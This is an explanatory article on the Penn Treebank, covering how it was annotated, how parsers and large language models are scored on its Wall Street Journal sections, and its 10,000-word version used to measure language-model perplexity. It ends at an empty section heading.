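# The Penn Treebank: from statistical parsing corpus to language-modeling benchmark

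## How the Penn Treebank was built and what it contains

The Penn Treebank is a large collection of American English text annotated for grammar. A team at the University of Pennsylvania, led by the computer scientist Mitchell Marcus, produced it between 1989 and 1996. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes the first phase, which ended in 1992. Researchers later used the corpus's Wall Street Journal articles to train and test parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Others used the words of the same articles, without the annotations, to test next-word prediction.

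A treebank is a body of text in which each sentence comes with its grammatical structure. In "Chris threw the ball", the last two words form a noun phrase (NP), the verb and that noun phrase form a verb phrase (VP), and Chris and the verb phrase form the sentence (S). Each of these groups is a constituent, and a parse tree shows how the constituents nest. Treebanks usually write the tree with brackets:

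`(S (NP Chris) (VP threw (NP the ball)))`

The linguist Geoffrey Leech coined the word "treebank". Sampson (2003), in *Reflections of a dendrographer*, recalls drawing parse trees by hand in 1983 for Leech and Roger Garside, who were developing a statistical parser at Lancaster and needed annotated sentences to train it. Almost all computational linguists at the time worked on sentences they had made up. Sampson noted down a few at a conference that year, among them "The man with the telescope and the umbrella kicked the ball". Published English is less tidy, so a parser meant to handle it had to be based on evidence from real text.

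Marcus's 1990 project statement, *Very Large Annotated Database of American English*, proposed the Penn corpus as training material for programs that learn language automatically, a reference standard for evaluating language systems, and a tool for research on the grammar and intonation of natural speech. A standard was needed because, without an agreed set of correct trees, nobody could say which of two parsers was better. American defence research agencies paid for most of the early work.

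### Tagging the words

Annotation began with part-of-speech tags, which give each word's grammatical class in its sentence. NN marks a singular noun, JJ an adjective and VBD a past-tense verb. The team started from the tags of the Brown Corpus, an older million-word sample of American English, and cut its 87 simple tags to 36 for words and 12 for punctuation and currency symbols. Other projects had moved toward larger tag sets. The London-Lund Corpus of spoken English had 197 tags, with the aim of giving every class of words with its own grammatical behaviour a separate tag.

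Marcus and colleagues preferred a short list of tags because they expected statistical programs to learn from the corpus. Such a program might count how often one tag follows another. There are 7,569 possible ordered pairs with 87 tags, compared with 2,304 with 48, and many pairs from the longer list would appear too rarely for a reliable estimate.

The team dropped tag distinctions that a user could recover from the word itself or from the parse tree. The Brown Corpus has separate verb tags for *be*, *do* and *have*, but the Penn list puts *is* and *sings* together under VBZ, the third person singular, because the word already shows which verb it is. The tag IN covers both prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, because the tree shows whether the word comes before a phrase or a clause. This doesn't work for about 2 million tokens of the 1992 corpus, which had tags but no trees.

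A shorter list of tags also left less room for inconsistency. In the Brown Corpus, *here* and *then* are tagged sometimes as adverbs and sometimes as "nominal adverbs", even in identical contexts. The Penn team did add one distinction, between the infinitive or imperative (VB) and the same form in the present tense (VBP). It also tagged words by their function where it could, so *one* in "the one" is tagged as a noun, while in the Brown Corpus it is always tagged as a number.

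PARTS, a statistical tagger that Kenneth Church had written at AT&T Bell Labs, assigned the initial part-of-speech tags, which annotators then corrected. It had an error rate of 3–5% on its own tagset, and converting its tags to the Penn tagset added about 4 percentage points, so 7–9% of the tags the annotators received were wrong. One of the paper's examples is a newspaper sentence that opens "Battle-tested industrial managers here always buck up nervous newcomers". The initial tags marked *Battle-tested* as a proper noun (presumably because of the capital letter), *buck* as an infinitive and *up* as a preposition. The annotator changed these to an adjective, a present-tense verb and a particle. The errors on *buck* and *up* probably arose in the conversion, because the PARTS tagset did not distinguish infinitives from present-tense verbs or prepositions from particles. Taggers built for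 the Penn tagset later replaced PARTS and reduced the initial error rate to 2–6%.

Annotators typed each corrected tag after the tagging program's original, which made the program's recurring errors easy to find. If they could not decide between two tags, they could enter both. They learned the task in under a month of part-time work and then corrected text at more than 3,000 words an hour.

### The experiment behind the method

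Correcting a program's tags may be faster than tagging by hand, but annotators may also miss the program's mistakes, so the team compared the two methods at the outset. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics worked on eight 2,000-word samples from the Brown Corpus, half of them fiction. Each tagged four samples by hand and then corrected PARTS output for the other four.

| Mean result | Tagging by hand | Correcting PARTS |
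|---|---|---|
| Minutes per 1,000 words | 44 | 20 |
| Disagreement between pairs of annotators | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Disagreement with a carefully checked answer key | 5.4% | 4.0% |

One sample inflated the disagreement and error rates for the correction task because it contained many instances of a symbol standing in for formulas, and the guidelines had no tag for that symbol. Without that sample, disagreement between annotators falls to 3.5% and error to 3.4%.

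Accuracy against the answer key matters more here than agreement between annotators, because four people who all leave the same machine error in place will agree and all be wrong. Correcting the machine's tags was still more accurate than hand tagging when measured against the key, but the design favoured it somewhat. The annotators had trained for 15 hours on correcting and only 6 on hand tagging, and they always did the hand tagging first. Practice alone probably cannot explain a twofold difference in speed, but it might explain a good part of the 1.4-point difference in error.

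Marcus and colleagues understated how much correction improved the tagging. They measured a 9.6% error rate in the raw PARTS output and reported that correction lowered it by about 4.2 percentage points, but they calculated this with the 5.4% error rate for hand tagging. The error rate after correction was 4.0%, so the reduction was 5.6 points.

### Building the trees

For the trees, too, people corrected a program's output. Fidditch, a parser by Donald Hindle, gave exactly one analysis of each sentence, so annotators had no alternatives to search through. It left a phrase loose whenever it could not determine where the phrase belonged. After an automatic step that removed some detail, its analysis of the sample sentence began like this:

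`(S (NP (ADJP Battle-tested industrial) managers) (? here) (? always) (VP buck))`

The question marks show loose pieces. Eight more followed, among them "up nervous newcomers", which Fidditch had parsed as a prepositional phrase, and the single word "ago". The annotator dragged each piece with a mouse to the constituent it belonged under, and added, removed or relabelled brackets where the parser had gone wrong. The corrected tree begins:

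`(S (NP Battle-tested industrial managers here) always (VP buck up (NP nervous newcomers) ...`

*Here* is now attached to the managers and *up* to the verb. The phrase beginning "with the tale", about some earlier visitors to Mexico, also goes under the verb because it describes how the managers encourage the newcomers. Grammar alone would allow the phrase to describe the newcomers themselves, but a reader rules this out from the meaning, which Fidditch could not use.

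Even a human reader can't resolve some attachments. In a sentence about a boatload of samurai warriors "blown ashore 375 years ago", the quoted words could describe either the warriors or the boatload, with no difference in meaning. The annotator attached them to the warriors and put a marker, called a "pseudo-attachment", at the boatload to record the other possibility. Annotators also used the label X for words that clearly formed a constituent but whose type was uncertain. The aim was to have annotators mark only structure they were sure of.

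The trees are skeletal: they leave out much of the detail a linguist might want. For example, "battle-tested industrial managers here" is given no internal structure. The detail was left out to make annotation faster. Marcus noted in a 1991 status report that speed had caused concern early on. Annotators correcting the full output of the Fidditch parser managed about 475 words an hour after six weeks. Reducing the output to a skeleton added 100–200 words an hour.

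Annotators gained another 150–200 words an hour when they no longer had to separate a verb's arguments from its adjuncts. Arguments are the phrases a verb calls for, such as "the ball" after "threw", and adjuncts are optional additions such as "yesterday". Little of value was lost, because annotators could not make the distinction consistently when they had to make it in every case. After three or four months, speeds ranged from about 750 to well over 1,000 words an hour. Marcus and colleagues calculated that even at 750 words an hour, five part-time annotators working three hours a day could produce 2.5 million words of trees a year.

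### Contents and errors in 1992

By November 1992 the corpus had the following parts. A token is a word, a punctuation mark or a split-off piece of a word, such as the *'s* in "children's".

| Source | Tagged tokens | Parsed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones newswire stories | 3,065,776 | 1,061,166 |
| Brown Corpus, retagged | 1,172,041 | 1,172,041 |
| Department of Energy abstracts | 231,404 | 231,404 |
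| News reports on terrorism in South America (MUC-3) | 111,828 | 111,828 |
| Library of America texts | 105,652 | 105,652 |
| IBM computer manuals | 89,121 | 89,121 |
| Department of Agriculture bulletins | 78,555 | 78,555 |
| Spoken air-travel enquiries (ATIS) | 19,832 | 19,832 |
| WBUR radio transcripts | 11,589 | 11,589 |
| Total | 4,885,798 | 2,881,188 |

The Wall Street Journal newswire made up 63% of the tagged text but only 37% of the parsed text, where the Brown Corpus had a larger share. The treebank always included other text, such as passages from Mark Twain and Herman Melville and advice on canning vegetables, although many later users worked only with the Journal material. *The Penn Treebank* (Marcus, Kim and colleagues, 1994) gave a higher figure for the parsed newswire, over 1.6 million words, but the 1993 total adds up only with the lower figure used here.

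Marcus and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the tags were wrong, which comes to roughly 147,000 tokens. They estimated an error rate well under 1% for the Library of America texts and the agricultural bulletins, because two annotators had corrected each text and the team had then resolved the disagreements. The team planned to reduce the error rate to about 1% across the whole corpus. The Wall Street Journal tags seem not to have received this correction. According to the Penn Treebank Project's notes to its 1995 release, they dated from the winter and spring of 1990, and only a few had changed since.

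The 1993 paper gives no error rate for the trees. Each parsed text had been corrected once, by one annotator, and only the Brown Corpus had then been quickly proofread for gross errors. Proofreaders could cover about 4,000 words an hour, which was too fast to check every prepositional phrase. Tests against these trees will therefore sometimes count a parser's correct analysis as an error.

### Later releases and access

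The skeletal trees showed which words belonged together but often left open who did what to whom, and many users wanted that information. The team responded with a new annotation style, Treebank II, which adds functions to the labels and links empty positions to the words that fill them. In "The ball was thrown by Chris", the verb phrase contains:

`(VP thrown (NP *-1) (PP by (NP-LGS Chris)))`

The asterisk marks where the object would be if the verb were active. Its index, 1, matches the one in NP-SBJ-1, the label that marks "The ball" as the surface subject. The label LGS marks Chris as the logical subject. A program can replace the asterisk with "the ball" and extract the predicate-argument structure, throw(Chris, ball). Other labels mark time, place, manner, direction and purpose.

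The manual grew from under 100 pages to about 300, but annotators still had trouble telling arguments from adjuncts. After many attempts to find a reliable test, the team gave up marking the distinction in the tree structure. It tried a looser tag, CLR, for phrases that an annotator strongly felt belonged with the verb. In a later overview, *The Penn Treebank*, Taylor, Marcus and Santorini judged that experiment largely unsuccessful because less experienced annotators struggled with the tag and agreement was poor.

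*Treebank-2* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1995) included about a million words of 1989 Wall Street Journal text in the new style. The project had picked 2,499 stories for parsing from a three-year collection of 98,732. An annotator corrected every tree at least once, and a second annotator revised about half of them. *Treebank-3* (Marcus, Santorini and colleagues, 1999) added newly parsed Brown Corpus text and telephone conversations from the Switchboard corpus, with hesitations and false starts marked. *English News Text Treebank* (Bies, Mott and Warner, 2015) revised the Wall Street Journal trees, and in 2016 the distributor restored 252 Wall Street Journal files that had been missing from *Treebank-3*.

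The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), a membership organisation that licenses language data, distributes the Penn Treebank. Under the terms in LDC's *Licensing*, universities, government bodies and non-members may use its data only for non-commercial linguistic research and education. A company may build commercial technology with data it received as a paying member, even after its membership lapses. A company that licenses the data without joining may not use the data even to test a product.

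### Language models, cross-entropy and perplexity

Language modeling requires only the text of the corpus, not the annotation. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. To score a model, a researcher runs it on test text that was not used in training and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next.

The cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. For a text of *N* words *w*₁, ..., *w*ₙ, with *n* = *N*:

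*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, ..., *w*ᵢ₋₁)

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, *e*ᴸ. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a text has four words and the model assigned them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Using base-2 logarithms, the losses for the words are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. The total is 8 bits and the average is 2 bits per word, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. Natural logarithms give an average loss of 1.386 per word and the same perplexity, since *e* to the power 1.386 is 4.

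A perplexity of 4 means that the model did as well on this text as one that always guesses uniformly among four words. A uniform guess among 10,000 words has a perplexity of 10,000. Because the loss is logarithmic, equal changes in loss produce equal percentage changes in perplexity. Cutting the loss by 0.1 in natural-log units lowers perplexity by about 10%, whether it starts at 200 or 20. Perplexity rises sharply when the model gives a very low probability to a word that does occur. If the model in the example had given the third word a probability of 1/1,024 instead of 1/8, the loss on that word would have been 10 bits, and the perplexity of the whole text would have risen from 4 to about 13.5.

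## Training and testing statistical parsers

A statistical parser learns from annotated trees which structures are common, and uses those statistics to choose a tree for a new sentence. It needs a way to choose because, as Roark (2001) explains in *Robust Probabilistic Predictive Syntactic Processing*, a grammar with enough rules to cover ordinary text allows a great many analyses of each sentence.

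### From trees to a grammar

The simplest statistical parser takes its grammar straight from the treebank, where each constituent counts as one use of a rule. The verb phrase in "Chris threw the ball" is one use of VP → V NP, the rule that a verb phrase can consist of a verb and a noun phrase. The program counts how often each rule occurs and divides by the number of constituents that have the label on the left of the arrow:

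*P*(*A* → *α*) = count(*A* → *α*) / count(*A*)

Here *A* is the label and *α* the sequence of parts below it. In the training trees Johnson used in *The effect of alternative tree representations on tree bank grammars*, 11.2% of noun phrases consist of a smaller noun phrase followed by a prepositional phrase (PP), so the rule NP → NP PP has a probability of 0.112. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of all its rules, and the probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of all its trees. Roark used this to predict words in *Probabilistic top-down parsing and language modeling*, as Ciprian Chelba and Frederick Jelinek had done with a parser of a different design.

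The program can find the most probable tree without listing every possible tree. It fills in a chart of every stretch of the sentence, starting with single words and ending with the whole sentence. For each stretch and each label, it keeps only the most probable analysis, which it uses to build longer constituents. It can safely discard the others because a rule's probability depends only on the labels. For example, if "the man" has two analyses as a noun phrase, the less probable one can never be part of the most probable tree.

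### The standard test

Researchers settled on a fixed division of the WSJ sections: 02–21 (39,832 sentences) for training, 22 for adjusting the parser during development, and 23 (2,416 sentences) for the final test. In 2000, *Measuring efficiency in high-accuracy, broad-coverage statistical parsing* called this choice of training and test sections the standard in the field. A researcher who adjusts a parser after seeing its results on section 23 is in effect training on the test data. Collins avoided this in *A New Statistical Parser Based on Bigram Lexical Dependencies* by using other sections for all development. The field as a whole has presumably still fitted its parsers to section 23 to some extent, since researchers have spent three decades keeping the designs that do well on it.

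The scoring compares the parser's constituents with those in the treebank. A constituent is correct if it covers the same words as a treebank constituent, ignoring punctuation, and has the same label. Part-of-speech tags do not count as constituents. Labelled precision is the share of the parser's constituents that are correct, and labelled recall is the share of the treebank's constituents that the parser found. Labelled F1 is their harmonic mean:

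*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Take the sentence "She saw the man with a telescope", and suppose that she was the one using the telescope. The correct tree then attaches the prepositional phrase to the verb:

`(S (NP She) (VP saw (NP the man) (PP with (NP a telescope))))`

This tree has six constituents. A parser that gives the telescope to the man attaches the phrase to the noun instead:

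`(S (NP She) (VP saw (NP (NP the man) (PP with (NP a telescope)))))`

The parser's tree has seven constituents because it wrongly groups "the man with a telescope" as a noun phrase. This changes who has the telescope, but the other six constituents all match the correct tree, so precision is 6/7, recall is 6/6, and F1 is 12/13, or 92.3%.

An error like this lowers the score even less in a longer sentence. Sentences in section 23 have about 19 constituents on average, and one extra bracket in a sentence of that size lowers a perfect F1 to 97.4%. Some early papers also counted crossing brackets, which are constituents that partly overlap a constituent in the treebank, but the telescope error produces none.

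The treebank's flat verb phrases help keep the penalty low. Some linguists would draw the correct tree with an extra verb phrase, "saw the man", inside the larger one. Both trees would then have seven constituents, six of them shared, and the same mistake would lower F1 to 85.7%. *Probabilistic Parsing Using Left Corner Language Models* observes more generally that the structure of Penn trees minimizes the penalty for some attachment errors and does not represent certain other attachment decisions.

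Parsers of this kind also ignored much of the annotation that the Treebank II style had added. Johnson, following earlier work by Eugene Charniak, deleted the empty positions and reduced every label to its basic category, so that NP-SBJ became NP. A parser trained on such trees can find the phrases in "The ball was thrown by Chris", but its output does not mark Chris as the one who threw the ball.

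### Why the plain grammar does poorly

Johnson trained a plain grammar of 14,962 rules on sections 02–21 and tested it on the 1,576 sentences in section 22 with 40 words or fewer. The parser received the part-of-speech tags as input. Precision was 73.5% and recall was 69.6%, for an F1 of 71.5%.

The parser attached prepositional phrases to the verb too often. In section 22, in a simple pattern like the one in the telescope sentence, the phrase attaches to the noun 279 times and to the verb 299 times. The parser attached it to the noun 67 times and to the verb 384 times.

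To explain the bias, Johnson considered an imaginary treebank that contains only the two kinds of tree, with noun attachment in 48% of them, as in the real training sections. Most of the rules in the two trees are the same, so only a few probabilities matter:

- Verb attachment needs the rule VP → V NP PP, which has a probability of 0.52.
- Noun attachment needs VP → V NP, with a probability of 0.48, and also NP → NP PP. Every tree has two simple noun phrases ("the man" and "a telescope"), but only 48% of trees have the larger noun phrase around them. The probability of NP → NP PP is therefore 0.48/2.48, or about 0.19.

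Multiplying 0.48 by 0.19 gives about 0.09 for noun attachment, against 0.52 for verb attachment. The grammar gives noun attachment only 15% of the probability, although it occurs in 48% of the trees. A parser that always returns the most probable tree would never produce noun attachment. In the real test, all 67 noun attachments came after an auxiliary verb.

The grammar gives NP → NP PP the same probability wherever the noun phrase occurs. In the imaginary treebank, however, the noun phrase after the verb has a prepositional phrase attached 48% of the time, and the one inside the prepositional phrase never does. To fix this, Johnson copied the label of the parent onto each constituent, so that a noun phrase under a verb phrase and one under a prepositional phrase became separate categories. This raised precision to 80.1%, recall to 79.3%, and the number of noun attachments to 217. More training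 data would probably not have helped as much, since a plain grammar reached only 77.2% precision and 72.8% recall even when Johnson trained it on section 22 and tested it on the same sentences.

The plain grammar also misparses some structures that occur in its training data. The treebank often attaches two prepositional phrases side by side to one noun phrase, and the rule for this, NP → NP PP PP, has a probability of 0.006. Applying NP → NP PP twice has a probability of 0.112 × 0.112, or about 0.0125, so the parser always nests the phrases instead. Johnson found that 1,327 of the grammar's rules were useless for this reason.

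Later parsers, including those of Slav Petrov and Dan Klein, extended this approach by learning which labels to split. But splitting labels does not help with another weakness of Johnson's parser, which used only part-of-speech tags and not the words themselves. "She saw the man with a telescope" and "She saw the man with a beard" have the same tags, so the parser must give them the same tree.

### Adding head words

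To use the words themselves, researchers gave each constituent a head word. The head of "the man" is *man*, and the head of "with a telescope" is *with*. A verb phrase takes its head from its verb, and a sentence takes its head from its verb phrase, so the head of both is *saw*. SPATTER, which Magerman described in *Statistical Decision-Tree Models for Parsing* in 1995, was an early parser that relied heavily on words. It made its parsing decisions with decision trees learned from the treebank, because Magerman thought grammars for most kinds of text were too complex to write by hand.

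Collins's 1996 parser was much simpler. It represented a tree as a set of simple noun phrases and a set of links between head words. In the telescope sentence, *with* could modify either *saw* or *man*. For each possible link, Collins counted how often the two words occurred in the same training sentence, then calculated the share of those cases in which one modified the other in the relevant way. If *with* and *saw* occurred together 20 times and *with* modified *saw* in 8 of them, the estimate would be 0.4.

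The model needed two refinements. First, words that are far apart rarely modify each other, even if they often go together. One of Collins's examples contains "sales of about $1.18 billion" and then two more uses of *of* much later in the sentence, neither of which modifies *sales*. The model therefore takes into account the order of the words, whether they are adjacent, and any verbs or commas between them. Second, most pairs of words are too rare to give a reliable count, so the model also uses counts for one word and the other's tag, or for the two tags alone.

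Collins measured what each part contributed, using all of section 23:

| Information used | Labelled recall | Labelled precision |
|---|---|---|
| Words and distance | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| Distance, with tags in place of words | 76.1% | 76.6% |
| Words, with only their order in place of distance | 80.9% | 83.6% |

Using information about words raised the model's score by almost nine points. However, the noun in a phrase such as *with a telescope* or *with a beard* still has no effect on where the model attaches the phrase, because the head of the phrase is *with* and the model scores each link separately.

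Magerman had reported 86% precision and recall for SPATTER on sentences of up to 40 words. Collins tested SPATTER on section 23 and found 84.9% labelled precision and 84.6% labelled recall on sentences of that length, and about half a point less on all sentences. The best version of Collins's own parser did slightly better, with 86.3% and 85.8% on the shorter sentences and 85.7% and 85.3% on all of them. Collins's next models, in *Three Generative, Lexicalised Models for Statistical Parsing*, generate the words and tags together with the tree. By 2000, head-word parsers by Charniak and Roark were also scoring between 85% and 90%.

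Ratnaparkhi's *A Linear Observed Time Statistical Parser Based on Maximum Entropy Models* pointed to another way to improve parsing. The parser had roughly 87% precision and 86% recall on Wall Street Journal text, but choosing the best of its 20 highest-scoring trees for each sentence would have given 93% on both measures. The parser often found a good tree but ranked it too low. Researchers later built rerankers, second programs that examine each of the listed trees as a whole and choose again.

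### Neural parsers

Most recent parsers have no grammar rules, which is why *Approximating CKY with Transformers* (2023) describes modern constituency parsing as "grammarless". In the design that Nikita Kitaev and Dan Klein published in 2018, a neural network takes the whole sentence as input and scores every stretch of words as a possible constituent. A chart search then finds the tree with the highest total score. Because the input includes *telescope*, that word can affect where the parser attaches the phrase.

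A second design treats parsing as translation. The network takes a sentence and outputs its tree as a sequence of symbols. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues introduced this approach in 2015. In *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing*, Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid (2026) applied it to BART, a network pretrained on large amounts of unannotated text. Such pretraining also helps parsers that score stretches of words. Versions of Kitaev and Klein's design use BERT, another pretrained network, and Yuanhe Tian and colleagues obtained the highest score listed below with a third, XLNet.

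| Parser | Labelled F1 | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grammar (Johnson) | 71.5 | Section 22, up to 40 words |
| Grammar with parent labels (Johnson) | 79.7 | Section 22, up to 40 words |
| SPATTER, as tested by Collins | 84.7 | Section 23, up to 40 words |
| SPATTER, as tested by Collins | 84.1 | Section 23, all |
| Head-word links (Collins) | 86.0 | Section 23, up to 40 words |
| Head-word links (Collins) | 85.5 | Section 23, all |
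| Parsing as translation (Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) | 88.3 | Section 23, all |
| Kitaev and colleagues with BERT, 2019 | 95.59 | Section 23, all |
| Tian and colleagues with XLNet, 2020 | 96.40 | Section 23, all |
| BART (Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid) | 96.24 | Section 23, all |

The F1 scores for the parsers before 2015 are calculated from their published precision and recall. Those for Vinyals, Kitaev and Tian come from the comparison by Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid. On all of section 23, the error fell by three quarters, from 14.5 points for Collins's 1996 parser to 3.6 for Tian's. The 2026 comparison lists no score higher than Tian's from 2020.

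It is hard to say how far a parser could improve on 96.4%, because the 1993 paper gives no error rate for the trees. Some sentences also have more than one correct parse, but the annotators rarely marked them. Johnson found only 27 pseudo-attachments, which mark such ambiguity, in the entire second release. Where the ambiguity is unmarked, a parser loses points for choosing the equally good alternative.

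### Text from outside the newspaper

A parser trained on the Wall Street Journal does much worse on other kinds of writing. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Constituency Parsing using LLMs*, tested parsers trained on sections 02–21 on 1,000 sentences from each of five other domains. The results for Kitaev and Klein's design and for Tian's were:

| Text | Kitaev and Klein | Tian and colleagues |
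|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, section 23 | 95.72 | 96.40 |
| Law | 92.06 | 91.71 |
| Online forums | 87.04 | 86.17 |
| Dialogue | 86.30 | 86.01 |
| Literature | 86.26 | 85.27 |
| Reviews | 84.34 | 83.41 |
| Average outside the newspaper | 87.20 | 86.51 |

For Kitaev and Klein's parser, the error triples from 4.3 points to 12.8. Annotation differences between the two treebanks may explain part of this increase, but the ranking of the two parsers matters more here. Tian's parser is 0.68 points better on section 23 but worse in every other domain, so at this level of accuracy, a small gain on the standard test is poor evidence that a parser is better at parsing English.

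*Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop for Kitaev and Klein's parser, from 95.82 to 87.43. Its analysis suggests that new combinations of parent and parts are one cause. On section 23, the parser was right about 96% of the time when it used a combination that occurs in the training trees, but only about 60% when it used a new one. Text from other domains probably needs new combinations more often.

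Extra training material helps a little. *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing* (2025) reports that a parser pretrained on an artificial treebank, made with a large language model, reached an average F1 of 88.52 over the same five domains. The artificial treebank accounted for 0.73 points of that score.

### Parsing by large language models

Large language models can attempt to parse from instructions alone. Bai and colleagues explained the constituent labels to GPT-4 and asked it to write bracketed trees. Its F1 was 73.00 on a sample of 500 test sentences, and five worked examples raised this only to 73.28. Zhang and colleagues obtained 73.38 with five examples. These scores are close to the score of Johnson's plain grammar, although Johnson's test had shorter sentences and supplied the tags.

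In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 produced trees that were too flat. It left out many of the treebank's inner constituents, so its recall was only 70.0%, compared with a precision of 77.1%. A person who had seen only five of the treebank's trees would probably make similar mistakes, since many of the groupings are conventions.

Other failures have little to do with grammar. LLMs sometimes repeated part of a sentence, left out words or changed them, as when "84" became "81". Without examples, 42% of the trees from the open model Qwen2.5-72B were invalid, for instance because the brackets did not match. Bai and colleagues scored invalid trees as zero, which gave an F1 of 57.99, compared with 72.56 on the valid trees alone. The usual scoring program skips invalid trees, so published LLM scores can differ by many points for this reason alone.

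Zhang and colleagues improved GPT-4's trees by checking them against the treebank. Their program looks up each combination of a parent and its parts in the training trees. If a combination never occurs there, the program finds up to five similar ones that do and gives sentences containing them to GPT-4, which then revises its answer. This raised F1 to 83.50, compared with 75.16 for randomly chosen examples.

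Training an LLM on the treebank works far better than prompting. Bai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B on all 39,832 sentences and reached 96.04, or 96.28 when they added two further models to check its output for invalid trees and altered words. That nearly matches the 96.40 of Tian's parser, but an LLM trained this way is itself a treebank-trained parser. It also loses more accuracy outside the newspaper, averaging 82.75 over the five other domains, or 85.2 with the checking models, compared with 87.20 for Kitaev and Klein's much smaller parser.

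GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 are old models, and their scores are a poor guide to what the LLMs of late 2026 could do. *A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank* (2026) offers a more recent comparison, but on a different task, dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it modifies and builds no constituents. Google's Gemini became competitive once the researchers retrieved suitable examples for its prompt, but a parser trained on all the available Arabic treebanks was still more accurate.

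## The 10,000-word version as a test of next-word prediction

Researchers who tested language models on the treebank's Wall Street Journal text mostly used a simplified copy with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Papers usually credit this copy to Tomas Mikolov of Brno University of Technology, as does NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, a web page that collects benchmark scores, but the simplified text is older. Chelba and Jelinek's *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Language Modeling* (1998) already used the 10,000-word vocabulary and the split that later became standard, with 929,564 words for training (sections 00–20), 73,760 for validation (sections 21–22) and 82,430 for testing (sections 23–24).

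### Predicting words from parse trees

Chelba and Jelinek wanted to know whether grammar helps predict the next word. Speech recognisers use these predictions to choose between words that sound alike. At the time, most used a trigram model, which estimates the probability of each word from the two words before it. Chelba's thesis, *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Natural Language Modeling*, notes that nearly all attempts to improve on the trigram in the previous 20 years had failed.

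A trigram model can use only *7* and *cents* to predict *after* in "the contract ended with a loss of 7 cents after trading", but the best clue is *ended*, seven words back. Chelba and Jelinek's model builds partial parse trees word by word and represents each finished constituent by its head word. Before predicting *after*, it can group "ended with a loss of 7 cents" into one constituent with the head *ended*. It then predicts *after* from the two most recent heads, *contract* and *ended*. Several partial trees are usually possible, so the model averages their predictions, giving more weight to the more probable trees.

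Chelba and Jelinek's parser-based model reached a perplexity of 158.28, compared with 167.14 for the trigram model. Mixing the two models lowered it to 148.90. Roark later obtained the same files from Chelba and Jelinek and reached 152.26 with a different parser, or 137.26 when it was mixed with a trigram model.

The 1998 parser processed 200 words a minute, so Chelba and Jelinek limited the training text to about a million words. Even at that size, a single pass would take more than three days. They chose the treebank for convenience.

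### The preprocessing

Roark describes three changes, which made the text more like speech. Chelba and Jelinek removed punctuation, replaced every number with N, and replaced every word outside the 10,000-word vocabulary with an unknown-word token. The standard version is also in lower case. Take this invented sentence:

`The contract ended with a loss of 7 cents, said a trader named Zbornik.`

It becomes:

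`the contract ended with a loss of N cents said a trader named [unknown]`

Here `[unknown]` stands for the unknown-word token. A model gets full credit for predicting that a number follows "a loss of", whether the number is 7 or 89. It also gets full credit for the name if it predicts only that a rare word is coming. Perplexities on this version are therefore not comparable with those on ordinary text.

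The changes also remove useful information. Roark's parser had 85.2% recall and 85.1% precision on the original test sentences. These fell to 82.4% and 82.9% with punctuation removed and numbers replaced by N. Limiting the vocabulary lowered each by less than another point.

### What Mikolov added

Mikolov (2012), in *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks*, acknowledges that many researchers had already used exactly this preprocessing. Mikolov's contribution was to make the text easy to get and to give newcomers a baseline to beat. The treebank required a licence, and Roark had needed to ask Chelba and Jelinek for their files. Mikolov posted the processed text online in a package of examples for a free toolkit that trains recurrent neural networks. On its web page, Mikolov and Kombrink say the toolkit is meant partly to provide strong baselines for later work.

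The thesis explains that the field needed this because researchers often tested on private data, chose preprocessing that favoured their own method, or compared it with a badly tuned baseline. Even a standard baseline's score could vary with its settings. A 5-gram model, which uses the previous four words, scored 148 on this text with a popular toolkit's default settings, which ignore some rare word sequences. It scored 141 when all sequences were kept. Comparing a new method with the weaker version could therefore make its improvement look seven points larger.

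### The 2011 comparison

In *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques* (2011), Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues compared most of the leading kinds of language model on this text. The table shows some of their results. Smoothing reserves some probability for word sequences that never occur in the training text. A cache raises the probability of words that have occurred recently.

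| Model | Alone | Mixed with the smoothed 5-gram |
|---|---|---|
| Trigram, older smoothing method | 165.2 | – |
| Structured model (uses parse trees) | 146.1 | 125.5 |
| 5-gram, best smoothing method | 141.2 | – |
| The same 5-gram with a cache | 125.7 | – |
| Recurrent network | 124.7 | 105.7 |
| All models, fixed weights | 83.5 | – |
| All models, adapting during the test | 79.4 | – |

A recurrent network processes one word at a time and updates a list of numbers that summarises all the words so far. It can therefore use words from further back than a 5-gram model can, and it needs no parse trees.

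Mixing models means averaging the probabilities they give each word. If one model gives *after* a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.3, an equal mixture gives it 0.2. In the best mixture with fixed weights, two groups of recurrent networks received 63% of the weight. Several models, including the plain 5-gram, received none because others already captured the same patterns.

Mikolov and colleagues chose the fixed weights behind the second-lowest score, 83.5, on the test text, though they expected the validation text to give almost the same weights. The lowest score, 79.4, comes from a mixture that adjusts its weights as it reads the test text, and some of its networks also keep learning from that text, a practice called dynamic evaluation. This is a fair test of prediction, since the model learns from a word only after predicting it, but fixed models don't get the same help.

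Mikolov and colleagues could make this comparison because other researchers had used the same text, divided the same way and with the same vocabulary, and were willing to share their results. They called this "quite rare" in language modeling. Perplexity depends on the text as well as the model, and can exceed 1,000 on a hard task or fall below 100 on an easy one. A 10% improvement on a private text is therefore hard to interpret. On this text, three trigram baselines from 1998, 2001 and 2011 scored 167.14, 167.02 and 165.2, so results from those years can be compared directly. A well-smoothed 5-gram, which uses no grammar, beats the earliest parser-based model, by Chelba and Jelinek, even when theirs is mixed with a trigram.

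### Later models trained only on this text

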